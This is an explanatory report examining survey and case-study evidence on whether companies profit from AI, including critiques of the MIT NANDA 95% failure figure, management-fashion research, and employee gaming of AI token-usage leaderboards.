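Out of 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot of a task-specific tool and five succeeded. The success rate is therefore 5% of all the organisations, or 25% of those that ran a pilot.

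| Organisations included | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Those that investigated a task-specific tool | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Those that piloted one | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The 95% therefore includes 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. The executive summary also gives 5% as the share of "integrated AI pilots" that were "extracting millions in value", but 5% of 20 pilots would be one success, not five. The two statements describe different groups and use different standards of success, and the chart supports only the first.

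Neither supports "zero return". An organisation could fail to implement a task-specific tool and still benefit from a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, and 40% had implemented one. Challapally and colleagues argue that general-purpose models mainly raise individual productivity, not profit, but they don't show that the models had no effect on profit. Their interview questions included whether an organisation had observed measurable ROI from any generative AI project. The answers could have tested their headline, but they don't report how many interviewees said yes.

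The definition of success also varies. In a note to the chart, a task-specific tool counts as successful if users or executives had said it caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit or both. In the executive summary, the 5% is the share that reached production. According to the appendix, success required deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and the researchers measured the effect on ROI six months after the pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so only pilots that finished by December 2024 could have been measured this way. The results therefore provide little evidence about the agents that companies bought in 2026.

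Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read Project NANDA's report several times and could not work out where its 95% figure came from. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes him as saying that "unsuccessful" in the report's chart "explicitly does not mean 'zero returns'". He called on Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report.

The samples are also very small. The chart draws on individual interviews, and if all 52 organisations are in it, 5% is two or three of them. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. The 25% success rate for pilots is even less certain because it comes from about ten organisations. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a rate between 7% and 65%. Challapally and colleagues call their figures "directionally accurate" and warn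 that sample sizes and definitions of success varied, but they left these warnings out of the executive summary.

The press made the claim simpler and stronger. In *MIT report*, an article for Fortune, Estrada (2025) announced that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Estrada defined the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a standard that appears nowhere in the original report. The article also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, points out that the original report was not publicly available when the article spread. Readers had to request a copy through an online form, so few of the people repeating the figure could have checked it.

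### What the report recommended

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures mainly on tools that don't remember, learn from feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommend AI agents that do, and name NANDA among the systems that will connect such agents. They also warn that companies are running out of time to choose a supplier.

According to Wiblin, all four authors had an interest in this conclusion. Two were MIT researchers working on agent frameworks, one was a Microsoft product manager who worked on agents, and one was the founder of a start-up developing them. The report says it was produced with Project NANDA and explains what NANDA builds, but Wiblin found no conflict-of-interest statement. The only reviewer it names, Pradyumna Chari, is also an author.

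The authors worked on the kind of product they recommended, and the claim that nearly everything else has failed is a strong argument for buying something new. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results. People who think today's tools lack memory may build better ones for that reason.

Another recommendation was to buy AI tools instead of building them. Challapally and colleagues say that partnerships with outside suppliers reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built in-house. Elsewhere they label the same figures as shares of all deployments, which are not success rates. If 12 deployments came from partnerships and six were built in-house, partnerships would account for two-thirds of deployments whether companies had tried 15 partnerships or 150. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, and they admit they have no precise data on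 that.

The report also warns that companies that choose outside suppliers may differ from those that build their own tools, so the comparison doesn't prove that buying works better. Comparisons between leaders and other companies usually have this problem. The report's conclusion nevertheless begins with the claim that successful organisations "buy rather than build".

### How much of the finding survives

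Kahn (2025) defended the result in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, acknowledging NANDA's incentive to find fault with current AI but seeing no sign that it had skewed the survey. Kahn also thought the result was similar to earlier ones. The consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots had failed to reach production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

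Both of those figures are about pilots, so the similarity is weaker than it looks. The comparable figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which reports that 75% of organisations that ran a pilot did not successfully implement the tool. That is between the other two figures, and each of the three is based on a different definition of failure.

Goedecke (2025) argues in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?* that ordinary IT projects fail about as often as AI projects. One study Goedecke cites, the 2015 CHAOS report, found a failure rate of 61%, rising to 98% for large, complex projects. But that study counted a project as successful if it finished in reasonable time, stayed within budget and satisfied its users. A project could meet that standard without raising profit, or miss it by finishing a year late and still be very profitable. Large IT projects do often disappoint,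 but their failure rates can't be compared directly with the 95% figure for AI.

Others relied on experience. Cognizant, which sells IT services, said the figure "rings true" even for people who doubt the exact calculation. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) reports that even critics think it reflects a feeling on many teams that the expected returns have not arrived. That may well be so, but quoting a precise number would require better data.

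Some of the criticism was weak too. Raynovich thought that a database of more than 130 companies that had reported gains from AI made a 95% failure rate impossible. But 130 successes would be 5% of 2,600 companies, so the database is consistent with that rate. Raynovich admits that the database is biased towards success.

The evidence supports a more modest finding, that by early 2025 few organisations had introduced a task-specific AI tool that made a large difference to them. McKinsey's survey that summer supports this, since only about 6% of its respondents were high performers. But nobody has shown that the other 95% of organisations in *The GenAI Divide* got nothing. Most of them had not tried a task-specific tool, and the report doesn't give the returns of those that used general-purpose ones.

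### What McKinsey asked in 2026

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed many more people than Challapally and colleagues did, and published much more about their methods. Eighty percent of their respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's EBIT to it. Dan Tinkoff calls the gap between individual gains and enterprise impact "striking".

Part of the gap comes from the questions. The 80% figure comes from a question that gave people who use AI in their own jobs a list of effects and asked which they had experienced. One choice was "Improves my productivity", which someone who saves ten minutes a week could pick as truthfully as someone who saves ten hours. To report an effect on EBIT, a respondent has to know something about the organisation's profit and believe that AI contributed to it.

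The 80% figure is also less representative of ordinary employees than it sounds. Of the 1,490 people who answered the question, 654 were top executives and another 424 were executives or senior managers, together making up 72% of the group. Individual contributors, who don't manage anyone, made up 13%. The productivity figure was similar at every level, but 47% of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one negative effect, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of more senior respondents.

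Neither the 37% nor the 6% changed in a year, although the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%. Some of the new projects may not have had time to pay off. The survey could also miss a small change, because even with random samples of this size, a rise of up to about three percentage points in the 37% would not be statistically significant.

McKinsey also asked about costs and revenue in particular departments. Savings were most common in supply chain management. Among respondents whose organisations used AI there, 41% reported lower costs, and most of these put the reduction at 10% or less. The chart of these results leaves out respondents who said that costs had risen or stayed the same, or who didn't know, so readers can't tell how many departments spent more because of AI.

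About 20% of respondents reported that operating costs had constrained AI use. High performers reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as others did. A company may reach its budget limit because a tool is useful and everyone wants it, so these reports don't necessarily show that AI isn't worth its price.

Respondents' predictions have been less reliable than their reports of the past year. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, though 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. Headlines about what executives expect from AI should therefore carry less weight than headlines about what they say has happened.

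### One company, several headlines

The surveys by EY and Wharton gave much higher figures for returns. In EY's, 98% of leaders reported a positive ROI. On its page about the AI Pulse survey, *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun* (July 2026), EY says executives must weigh the cost of acting on AI against "the price of inaction". Few leaders who have approved AI spending would want to call it a loss, and EY has a commercial reason to remind those who haven't that waiting is also expensive.

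Researchers at the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a market research firm, surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies. According to their *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (October 2026), 80% of the leaders reported a positive ROI, but only 28% called it strongly positive. They counted anyone at manager level or above as a leader, which may be one reason their 80% is lower than EY's 98%.

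The company in the earlier example spent $450,000 on a chatbot, gained $540,000 and had an EBIT of $100 million. It would count as a success in some of these surveys and a failure in others. The questions below are paraphrases.

| Survey | Question | The company's answer | Respondents or organisations with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Has AI brought a positive ROI? | Yes | 98% |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | Is the ROI positive? | Yes | 80% |
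| Wharton and GBK Collective | Is it strongly positive? | Possibly | 28% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Has AI added anything to EBIT? | Yes, if the respondent knows about the $90,000 | 37% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Is AI responsible for at least 5% of EBIT, and is its value significant? | No | 6% |
| Challapally and colleagues | Has a task-specific tool had a marked and sustained effect? | No, because the chatbot is a general-purpose tool | 5% |

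The percentages come from different groups of people surveyed at different times, so the table doesn't show how one group would answer all six questions. The figures are consistent with most companies having a positive ROI while very few owe a large share of their profit to AI. They are also consistent with many respondents having said "positive" without comparing benefit with cost.

Answers also depend on a respondent's position. In the Wharton and GBK Collective survey, 78% of leaders thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. Similarly, 73% of leaders said that AI had significantly changed workflows, compared with 58% of employees. A survey of leaders alone would not have shown this disagreement.

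Wharton and GBK Collective headlined their finding that 35% of departments that measured AI against growth, such as higher sales, reported a strong ROI, compared with 13% of those that looked only at efficiency. They present this as a sign that how companies measure value affects their returns.

Differences in what departments count could produce this result even if every project were equally good. Suppose an AI project costs $1 million, cuts other costs by $1.1 million and brings in $400,000 of extra margin from new sales. A department that counts only the savings would report an ROI of 10%, while one that also counts the new margin would report 50% for the same project.

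Departments may also choose growth measures because they have growth to show. The same doubt applies to the finding that companies with one approved AI platform did better than those still experimenting, by 50% to 9%. A company that has found a tool that works is likely to stop experimenting and approve it. Buying a single platform for everyone before finding one that works could commit the company to the wrong one.

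### A test for survey figures

Five questions are usually enough to decide how much a figure about AI returns can support.

- Who answered? A chief executive may know the company's profit but not how much time a tool saves, and a programmer may know the reverse. People at an AI conference may be unusually keen on AI or unusually frustrated with it.
- What counted as a return? Time saved, positive ROI, any effect on EBIT and 5% of EBIT are very different standards. It also matters whether the failures include companies that never tried the tool.
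- Over what period? Six months may be too short for a large project, and results from 2024 say little about agents sold in 2026.
- Compared with what? A good answer is a control group, or at least a record of costs before the project began. None of the surveys by McKinsey, EY, Wharton and GBK Collective, or Challapally and colleagues had a control group of similar companies without AI, so none can show what AI caused.
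- Who paid, and what do they sell? A commercial interest doesn't make a figure wrong. It is a reason to find the original question before repeating the headline, especially when the survey recommends something its publisher sells.

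## Management books and the spread of management fashions

Executives who want more guidance than a survey offers may turn to management books. Two well-known books on AI come from McKinsey and Deloitte, which also publish surveys. Like the surveys, the books advise readers to copy successful companies. A book has room to tell each company's story, which makes the advice more vivid but not better supported.

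Earlier techniques became popular in much the same way. Eric Abrahamson of Columbia University developed a theory of how this happens in articles published in 1991 and 1996. The 1996 article, *Management Fashion*, defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief", spread by people who promote management techniques, that a technique is at the forefront of rational management progress.

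### Why managers need new techniques

Abrahamson argues that shareholders, employees and others expect managers to be rational, which means using the most efficient means to important ends, and to make progress, which means using new and better techniques over time. It is often unclear which technique is most efficient, so managers can satisfy these people by using one that is widely believed to be. No technique can satisfy them for long, because it stops looking like progress once every company has it.

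Consultancies, business schools, the business press and management gurus compete to meet the demand for management fashions. Abrahamson calls them fashion setters and describes four stages in their work.

1. Creation: they sense what managers are beginning to want and come up with many techniques.
2. Selection: they pick the few that they think will satisfy managers.
3. Processing: they work out an argument that the technique serves an important goal and improves on what came before.
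4. Dissemination: they promote it to managers through books, articles and other media.

Interest in the technique then rises, peaks and falls. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) found in *Management fashion* that the shape of this curve depends on when different kinds of promoters start and stop promoting the technique.

In 1991 Abrahamson attributed managers' demand for fashions to collective taste, as with clothes. The 1996 theory adds technical and economic causes, because managers also adopt fashions to solve real problems. A technique can therefore be both fashionable and useful. Some readers still took the theory as an attack on consultants and gurus. Abrahamson replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996) that fashions deserve serious study because they aren't purely psychological.

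### Quality circles in the 1980s

A quality circle is a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. American companies took up the idea when they were losing customers to Japanese competitors. Nearly a third of US organisations with more than 500 employees told the New York Stock Exchange that they had adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. Abrahamson cites another estimate that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had adopted them.

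The number of articles about quality circles grew rapidly until 1983 and fell back to its earlier level by 1986. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted quality circles had abandoned them by 1987. These figures imply that about 450 of the 500 companies adopted them and fewer than 90 still had them by 1987.

The declining popularity of quality circles doesn't prove that they were useless. Abrahamson points out that a technique can also lose popularity because outside conditions change and the problem it addressed becomes less pressing. Quality seems to have remained a pressing problem, though, since many large companies began broader quality programmes in the late 1980s.

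### What companies gain from following a fashion

In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) tested whether companies associated with management fashions do better. They studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations and three ideas popular in the early 1990s: quality programmes, teams and employee empowerment.

They measured each company's connection with these ideas in three ways. The first two measures counted press articles that mentioned both the company and one of the ideas, the first relative to the company's size and the second as a share of all articles about it. The third recorded whether the company had seriously introduced total quality management (TQM), a company-wide effort to improve quality. They based this on George Easton and Sherry Jarrell's interviews with managers, which identified 36 of the 100 companies as TQM users.

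None of the three measures predicted an improvement in profitability over three to five years. But the executives, directors and financial analysts in Fortune magazine's annual survey admired companies associated with the ideas more, and rated them as more innovative and better managed. Between 1991 and 1995, TQM users gained about 0.35 points in reputation compared with companies of similar size, profitability and earlier reputation. The average score was 6.7. Profitability one standard deviation above average added only about 0.23 points.

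Press coverage improved a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein controlled for whether the company used TQM. Chief executives of companies associated with the ideas also received higher salaries and bonuses, but not higher long-term pay, which usually depends on performance targets. The ideas did not affect how people rated a company's financial soundness, which is easier to check than the quality of its management.

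If AI now has the same effect, a chief executive could earn a bigger bonus from an AI programme that does nothing for shareholders. Evidence of a reward supports the legitimacy motive more strongly than a survey of executives' opinions does, but it doesn't show that executives adopted the techniques to get the reward.

The finding on profit is uncertain. The estimated effect of TQM on profitability was slightly positive, but the margin of error ran from a small decrease to an increase of about half a standard deviation. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that data on individual plants, or on defects and customer satisfaction, might have given better results. Some companies they counted as non-users may also have had TQM programmes.

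Easton and Jarrell (1998) reached a different conclusion. They compared 108 TQM users with similar companies and found that TQM improved both accounting results and share returns, especially at companies that had adopted it most fully. Their study is better evidence on profit because it included three times as many TQM users as Staw and Epstein's. There is therefore stronger evidence that following management fashions wins companies admiration than that it brings them no financial benefit.

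Ping Wang ran a similar test on information technology, summarised in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*. Wang studied 109 large companies and eight technologies that had been in fashion, including customer-relationship software and e-commerce. When the number of articles linking a company with a fashionable technology rose by 1%, the company's reputation score was 0.52% higher the following year, even if it had not invested in the technology.

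Wang adds in the full paper (MIS Quarterly, 2010) that companies that did invest performed worse at first but better in the long run. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a new technology, so an early loss doesn't show whether the investment will eventually produce a gain.

### How a worthless method can fill a book

Suppose 1,000 companies adopt a method that has no effect, and each has an even chance of beating the median company in any year. The number that beat it five years running would be about

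1,000 × 0.5⁵ = 31.

An author could visit all 31 companies, learn that every one used the method, and write a book about them. The book would leave out the other 969 companies, which also used it. This is selection on success, and it can make even a harmful method look good.

| Effect of the method | Chance of beating the median each year | Companies that do so five years running |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45% | 18 |
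| None | 50% | 31 |
| Helpful | 55% | 50 |

An author who needs 15 case studies could find them in any of the three rows. Over ten years of results, about 109 of the 1,000 companies using the worthless method would have been above the median for at least five years in a row at some point. Readers could discover the problem by following the 31 companies after publication, since about half would fall below the median the next year.

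Interviews with successful companies can also be misleading, because people who know that a company is successful tend to assume that its leaders, culture and strategy are good too. The business professor Phil Rosenzweig described this problem in *The Halo Effect* (2007). One of his examples is Cisco, which makes network equipment. Journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill at buying other companies while its shares were soaring, then found fault with both after the shares collapsed in 2001.

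Barry Staw showed the same bias in a 1975 experiment. He had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered better communication and more team spirit, although the groups had not really differed. The Fortune ratings that Staw later used also show signs of a halo effect. A company's overall reputation and the rated quality of its management correlated at 0.96, so raters barely distinguished between the two.

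A manager whose company has profited from AI may sincerely remember a clear vision and strong leadership, even if the project had neither. Project plans and budgets written before anyone knew the result would be better evidence than these memories.

### What the AI books offer as evidence

*All-in on AI* (2023) bases its advice on organizations chosen for their success with AI. Thomas Davenport, an academic, wrote it with Nitin Mittal, who headed Deloitte's AI business when the book came out, according to Deloitte's *All-In on AI* (2023). In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Davenport and Mittal explain that they identified 30 companies and government agencies that had "gone all in on AI—and reaped the benefits", and drew from them ten actions for others to follow.

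The 30 organisations were selected for meeting both parts of that description, so they could not include one that went all in and lost money. The same article cites a survey in which fewer than 40% of the companies that had invested in AI had achieved business gains over the previous three years. Davenport and Mittal conclude that a company can make only limited progress with pilots and experiments. The companies without gains might have needed to commit more, as Davenport and Mittal suggest, but they might also have been right to limit their commitment.

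The book appeared in January 2023, so its cases are mostly about older kinds of AI. Deloitte sells the kind of transformation that the book recommends, and Mittal has since become Deloitte's Global AI leader. In the early 1990s Davenport helped popularise business process re-engineering, a management fashion for redesigning a company's work from scratch. In 1995 he called it "the fad that forgot people".

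The second edition of *Rewired* (Lamarre, Smaje and colleagues, 2026), a 624-page book published in April, explains six capabilities that the authors believe every company needs, including a plan for the transformation. All five are current or former senior partners at McKinsey, which sells help with developing these capabilities.

McKinsey's *Rewired 2.0* draws on more than 30 case studies and says that companies that successfully transform with AI can raise their EBITDA by roughly 20%. Business Data Solutions' *Rewired (2nd ed., 2026)* lists the four longest cases, which cover DBS Bank, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, LATAM Airlines and Toyota Motor North America. Readers can learn from these cases how large companies organised such a programme, but not how often similar programmes fail.

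The 20% figure has the same weakness, because it describes only companies that succeed. If one company in ten succeeded and gained 20%, and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 2%. McKinsey's *Transform to outcompete* (2026) instead gives the figure as "up to 20 percent", which would make 20% the best result rather than a typical one. In McKinsey's survey that spring, only 6% of respondents met the 5% standard for high performers.

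EBITDA, or profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, can also make an AI project look more profitable than it is, because much of the cost of building software can appear as amortisation. Suppose a company with an annual EBITDA of $100 million spends $150 million on an AI system and spreads the cost over five years. If annual EBITDA then rises by 20%, or $20 million, annual EBIT still falls by $10 million because it deducts $30 million of amortisation.

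In McKinsey's *Building the “how” in AI transformation* (2026), a co-author of the new edition describes radical acceleration since the first, from models that gave people insights to AI agents, but adds that the book's central lesson still holds. Abrahamson's theory would predict this kind of message, since managers want advice that looks both modern and dependable. The message may also be true, since AI agents did change a great deal between the editions, and Lamarre and colleagues added chapters on redesigning work around them and on the economics of AI transformations.

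In *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), Harvard Business School professors Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani argue that companies built around software and data can grow without many of the limits that hold back traditional ones. One of their main cases is Ant Financial, the Chinese payments and lending company. Few established companies could copy Ant, because it had digital records of its customers' payments from the start. Iansiti also co-founded a consultancy, Keystone Strategy, so the book's advice is not purely academic.

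Ant was an impressive example to choose in January 2020. That November, Chinese authorities halted its sale of shares, and they later made it restructure. Its AI still worked, but a company's success often depends on things that a book about AI leaves out.

In *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes mainly for individuals. He draws on his own experience with chatbots and on controlled experiments, including one with BCG consultants that he helped run. Such experiments are much better evidence of cause than stories about successful companies, but they measure how people perform particular tasks, not whether their employers earn more.

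Mollick gains readers and speaking invitations from interest in AI, but has less to gain than a consultancy from any one company's budget. He advises people to try AI on almost everything. An employee can test that advice in an afternoon, while a company that follows *Rewired* may spend years and millions of dollars before it finds out whether the book's advice was good.

### Fashions that left lasting improvements

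A book that chooses its examples because they succeeded is poor evidence that a method works, but the method may still work. Robert Cole, whom Staw and Epstein cite, concluded that TQM contributed to an unmistakable improvement in the quality of American products and narrowed the gap with Japan. If every carmaker reduces its defects, customers get better cars but no carmaker necessarily becomes more profitable than its rivals, so comparing companies' profits would miss the benefit.

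The experiment with Indian textile plants supports this more directly. The routines that raised productivity there included recording and analysing defects, which the quality movement had promoted for years. A book that persuaded a plant manager there to do this could have been worth many times its price.

Books can also help managers make sense of their work. David Collins argues in *The fad motif in management scholarship* that academics are too quick to dismiss popular ideas as fads, and that these ideas offer substantial accounts of what managers face. This is a good reason to read such books, but a book can describe a problem that managers recognise and still offer the wrong solution.

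### Whether books change what companies do

In *Podcasting Management*, Madsen and Slåtten (2025) quote Kjell Arne Røvik's earlier description of management literature as "probably the single most important medium" for spreading ideas about how to run organisations. That is an informed judgement, but neither it nor their essay measures how many companies adopted an idea because of a book. There seems to be no good estimate of this number for AI books.

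Sales figures would not show whether management books led companies to buy AI. After ChatGPT's release, companies would have bought more AI and executives would have bought more books about it even if nobody had acted on the books' advice. An executive who has already decided may also buy a book to persuade colleagues. The quality-circle figures are ambiguous in the same way. Many large companies had adopted the circles before the number of articles peaked, so some of the publicity must have followed adoption.

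A publisher could test whether a management book leads companies to start AI projects by sending it to a random half of 2,000 chief executives and comparing the two groups' projects a year later. In Menkhoff's experiment with German firms, information about productivity gains later led some of them to adopt AI, which suggests that a book might also have an effect. But the firms received a short summary of research findings, which is very different from a book of success stories.

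Books also compete with faster media. Madsen and Slåtten argue that podcasts let consultants and entrepreneurs reach managers without an editor's approval, and that hosts can come to seem like personal advisers. Managers can ask chatbots for advice too. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports researchers' warnings that AI tends to answer workplace questions with fashionable management ideas. Managers could then get the same advice from a book, a consultant and a chatbot, and mistake it for three independent opinions.

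### Is AI itself a management fashion?

Abrahamson's theory is about management techniques, so it applies more naturally to advice about AI, such as appointing a chief AI officer or setting up a transformation office, than to language models themselves. That advice could go out of fashion while companies continue to use the software, just as they kept their websites after the excitement about e-commerce passed.

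Recent studies differ on how far AI resembles earlier fashions. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) argues that pressure to look "AI-enabled" often produces symbolic adoption. *AI in Action* examines how seven organisations turned AI hype into practice, and sorts the outcomes into transformative, operational and illusionary. The seven cases show that hype can lead to any of these outcomes, but they are too few to show how often each occurs.

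Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi give a more favourable account, summarised in the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). They analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's release. Because anyone could try the chatbot, people corrected each other's wildest predictions, and the discussion became more sensible as they learned what it could do.

This probably works less well for corporate AI projects. Anyone can check whether a chatbot writes a decent letter, but outsiders can't check whether an insurer's AI agent has made claims cheaper to process. The posts are also from 2022 and 2023, before companies had much experience with agents.

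The use of AI has not shown the usual sign of a fashion, a rise followed by a steep fall. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study that combined data on investment, public interest, adoption and media coverage and found no peak yet. It suggests that improvements in the technology keep resetting people's expectations. By contrast, a quality circle meeting in 1986 worked much as it had in 1980.

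Fashion may influence some AI projects more than others. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* argues that companies are more likely to copy each other when the gains from an innovation are hard to quantify, as with quality circles. The gains from chatbot licences for all staff are harder to quantify than those from customer-support systems. If the argument holds for AI, companies should be quicker to copy rivals that cancel chatbot licences than rivals that cancel support systems.

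## What companies measure in place of a return, and how to measure one

A company that gives every employee a chatbot can easily find out how many people logged in last week, because the supplier's software counts users and tokens automatically. Unless it also sets up a comparison, it won't know what the same work would have cost without AI, so reports to the board often give activity figures instead of a return.

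### Licences, users, tokens and hours

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | How many people could use the tool | Whether anyone does |
| Active users | Whether staff come back to it | Whether they use it for anything valuable |
| Prompts or tokens | How heavily staff use it, and much of the cost | Whether the answers were any good |
| Number of pilots | How much the company is trying out | How many pilots worked, or should have stopped |
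| Hours staff say they saved | Where staff find the tool helpful | Whether the estimates are right, and what happened to the time |

Low use can reveal a failed project, because an unused licence earns nothing, but a project can have high use and still fail. If one programmer gives a coding agent clear instructions, it might fix a fault with 200,000 tokens. If a colleague's instructions are vague and the agent needs ten attempts, the same repair might take two million, and a company that judges staff by token count would rate the colleague ten times as advanced.

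Hours saved come closer to measuring a benefit, but companies usually estimate them from employees' memory of how long a task used to take. Suppose 1,000 employees say a chatbot saves them two hours a week. At $50 an hour over 46 working weeks, a manager could report a benefit of $4.6 million. That figure leaves out the time colleagues spend correcting the chatbot's mistakes, and it counts every saved hour as a financial gain.

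Some advisers want companies to measure more than money. Deloitte proposes "Return-on-Autonomy", which covers how AI changes what a company can do as well as what it costs or saves. A new capability can be valuable before it earns anything, but an insurer that can now quote a price in five minutes should be able to say how many more policies it expects to sell as a result, and by when, so that it can later tell whether the project failed.

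### When usage becomes a target

Before anyone rewards the use of AI, the people who use it most are often those who find it most helpful, so a count of use is some evidence of its value. Once managers reward use, people also use AI to please them, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

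Several large companies have set usage targets or something close to them. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Later that year Meta's head of personnel said that from 2026 the company would expect staff to show "AI-driven impact", as Fortune (2026) reports. In January Meta changed its reviews so that the best performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more.

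Impact is the right thing to reward, but it is harder to observe than token use. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. It recorded about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, and engineers told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work.

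Gergely calculates that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks the real bill could have been nearer $100 million. The higher figure works out to $15 per million tokens, which is too high for agents that re-read the same text many times, because AI developers charge less for repeated text. Even $100 million would be almost $1,200 per employee for the month. The leaderboard disappeared in April 2026 after press coverage. Meta said the employee had taken it down without the company asking.

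An engineer told Gergely that a desktop tool at Salesforce showed programmers their own spending next to an expected minimum of $100 on one coding product and $70 on another. Some programmers asked the AI to build products that had nothing to do with their jobs. Others looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spent 10% more each month than the previous month's average, spending would triple in a year without any extra useful work.

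A Microsoft engineer described asking the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, even though getting the answers that way was ten times slower. The engineer also had it build features that nobody intended to use. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to top Microsoft's leaderboard.

Amazon told its staff that token use would not count in performance reviews. But several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching, and some ran trivial tasks to climb the company's ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). A ranking can act as a target even if the company says it isn't one. Amazon later dropped the ranking, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

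The leaderboards may also discourage the sharing of good ideas they were meant to encourage. DORA, a research programme on software development, has heard of programmers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead. It also warns that people rewarded for volume may accept poor code without checking it properly. One Meta engineer blamed some of the company's outages on careless use of AI.

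### The bills

Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months, according to Fortune (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that by June, Uber, Meta, AT&T and Walmart were limiting their staff's use of AI. One Microsoft employee reportedly spent $28,000 on AI in 28 days before the company tightened its rules (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*).

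In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Bain & Company consultant Jue Wang describes large clients with 20,000 programmers who each use about $200 of tokens a month. That comes to $4 million a month. Wang says clients' token costs have been doubling almost every other month. If that continued for six months, the monthly bill would reach $32 million.

It isn't clear how much of this the targets caused. Most accounts of padding come from unnamed engineers at a few technology companies, and nobody has published what share of tokens went to pointless tasks. Bills would have risen even without leaderboards, because agents call a model many times to complete one task. Constantin reports that agents tripled companies' AI bills even though the price of a token fell sharply.

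### The case for making people practise

Employers have a reasonable argument for pushing people to use AI. Staff have to learn which tasks it does well, and they may work more slowly while they learn. If each employee judges the tool by the first week, many will give up too early. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard was unhealthy but agreed that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

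Some executives go much further. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a full salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. If that is right, Meta doubled the engineer's cost and got at least two and a half times as much work per dollar. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use $250,000 of tokens. Such an engineer would have to produce 50% more to cover their cost.

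Neither statement justifies a minimum token spend for everyone. Bosworth's example was one exceptional person, and Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens. An ordinary programmer who spends as much without getting the same results only raises the company's costs.

Shopify shows how a company can encourage practice with AI tools while reducing waste. In 2025, when AI coding tools were weaker and many programmers had not tried them, it celebrated its heaviest users. It has since renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people don't compete to top it. If someone's spending jumps within a day, Shopify can cut off access until that person confirms it was deliberate. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, also asks the biggest spenders what they are building, which would make it embarrassing to inflate their usage. Thawar found it more useful to see who used the most expensive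 tokens than who used the most tokens, because expensive tokens tended to come from demanding work.

Gergely thinks Shopify's approach worked, but the evidence is Thawar's own account, which shows that people tried the tools, not that Shopify earned more. A company that defends usage targets as a way to get employees to practise could set an end date for them, then check whether the teams that practised most handle more work or make fewer errors, as they should if the practice helped.

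Many companies seem in no hurry to reach that point. *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an executive whose company's token spending rose from an estimated $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. The executive did not want to limit it for fear that people would stop using AI. That may be wise, but an increase of that size could also pay for a good deal of measurement.

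### How many companies measure returns

The most quoted recent figure is that 28% of companies have measured their return on AI. It comes from a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by Komprise, a data management company. *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 38% had quantified ROI in customer service, 28% in employee productivity, 28% in the speed of decisions, 26% in revenue growth and 21% in operational savings.

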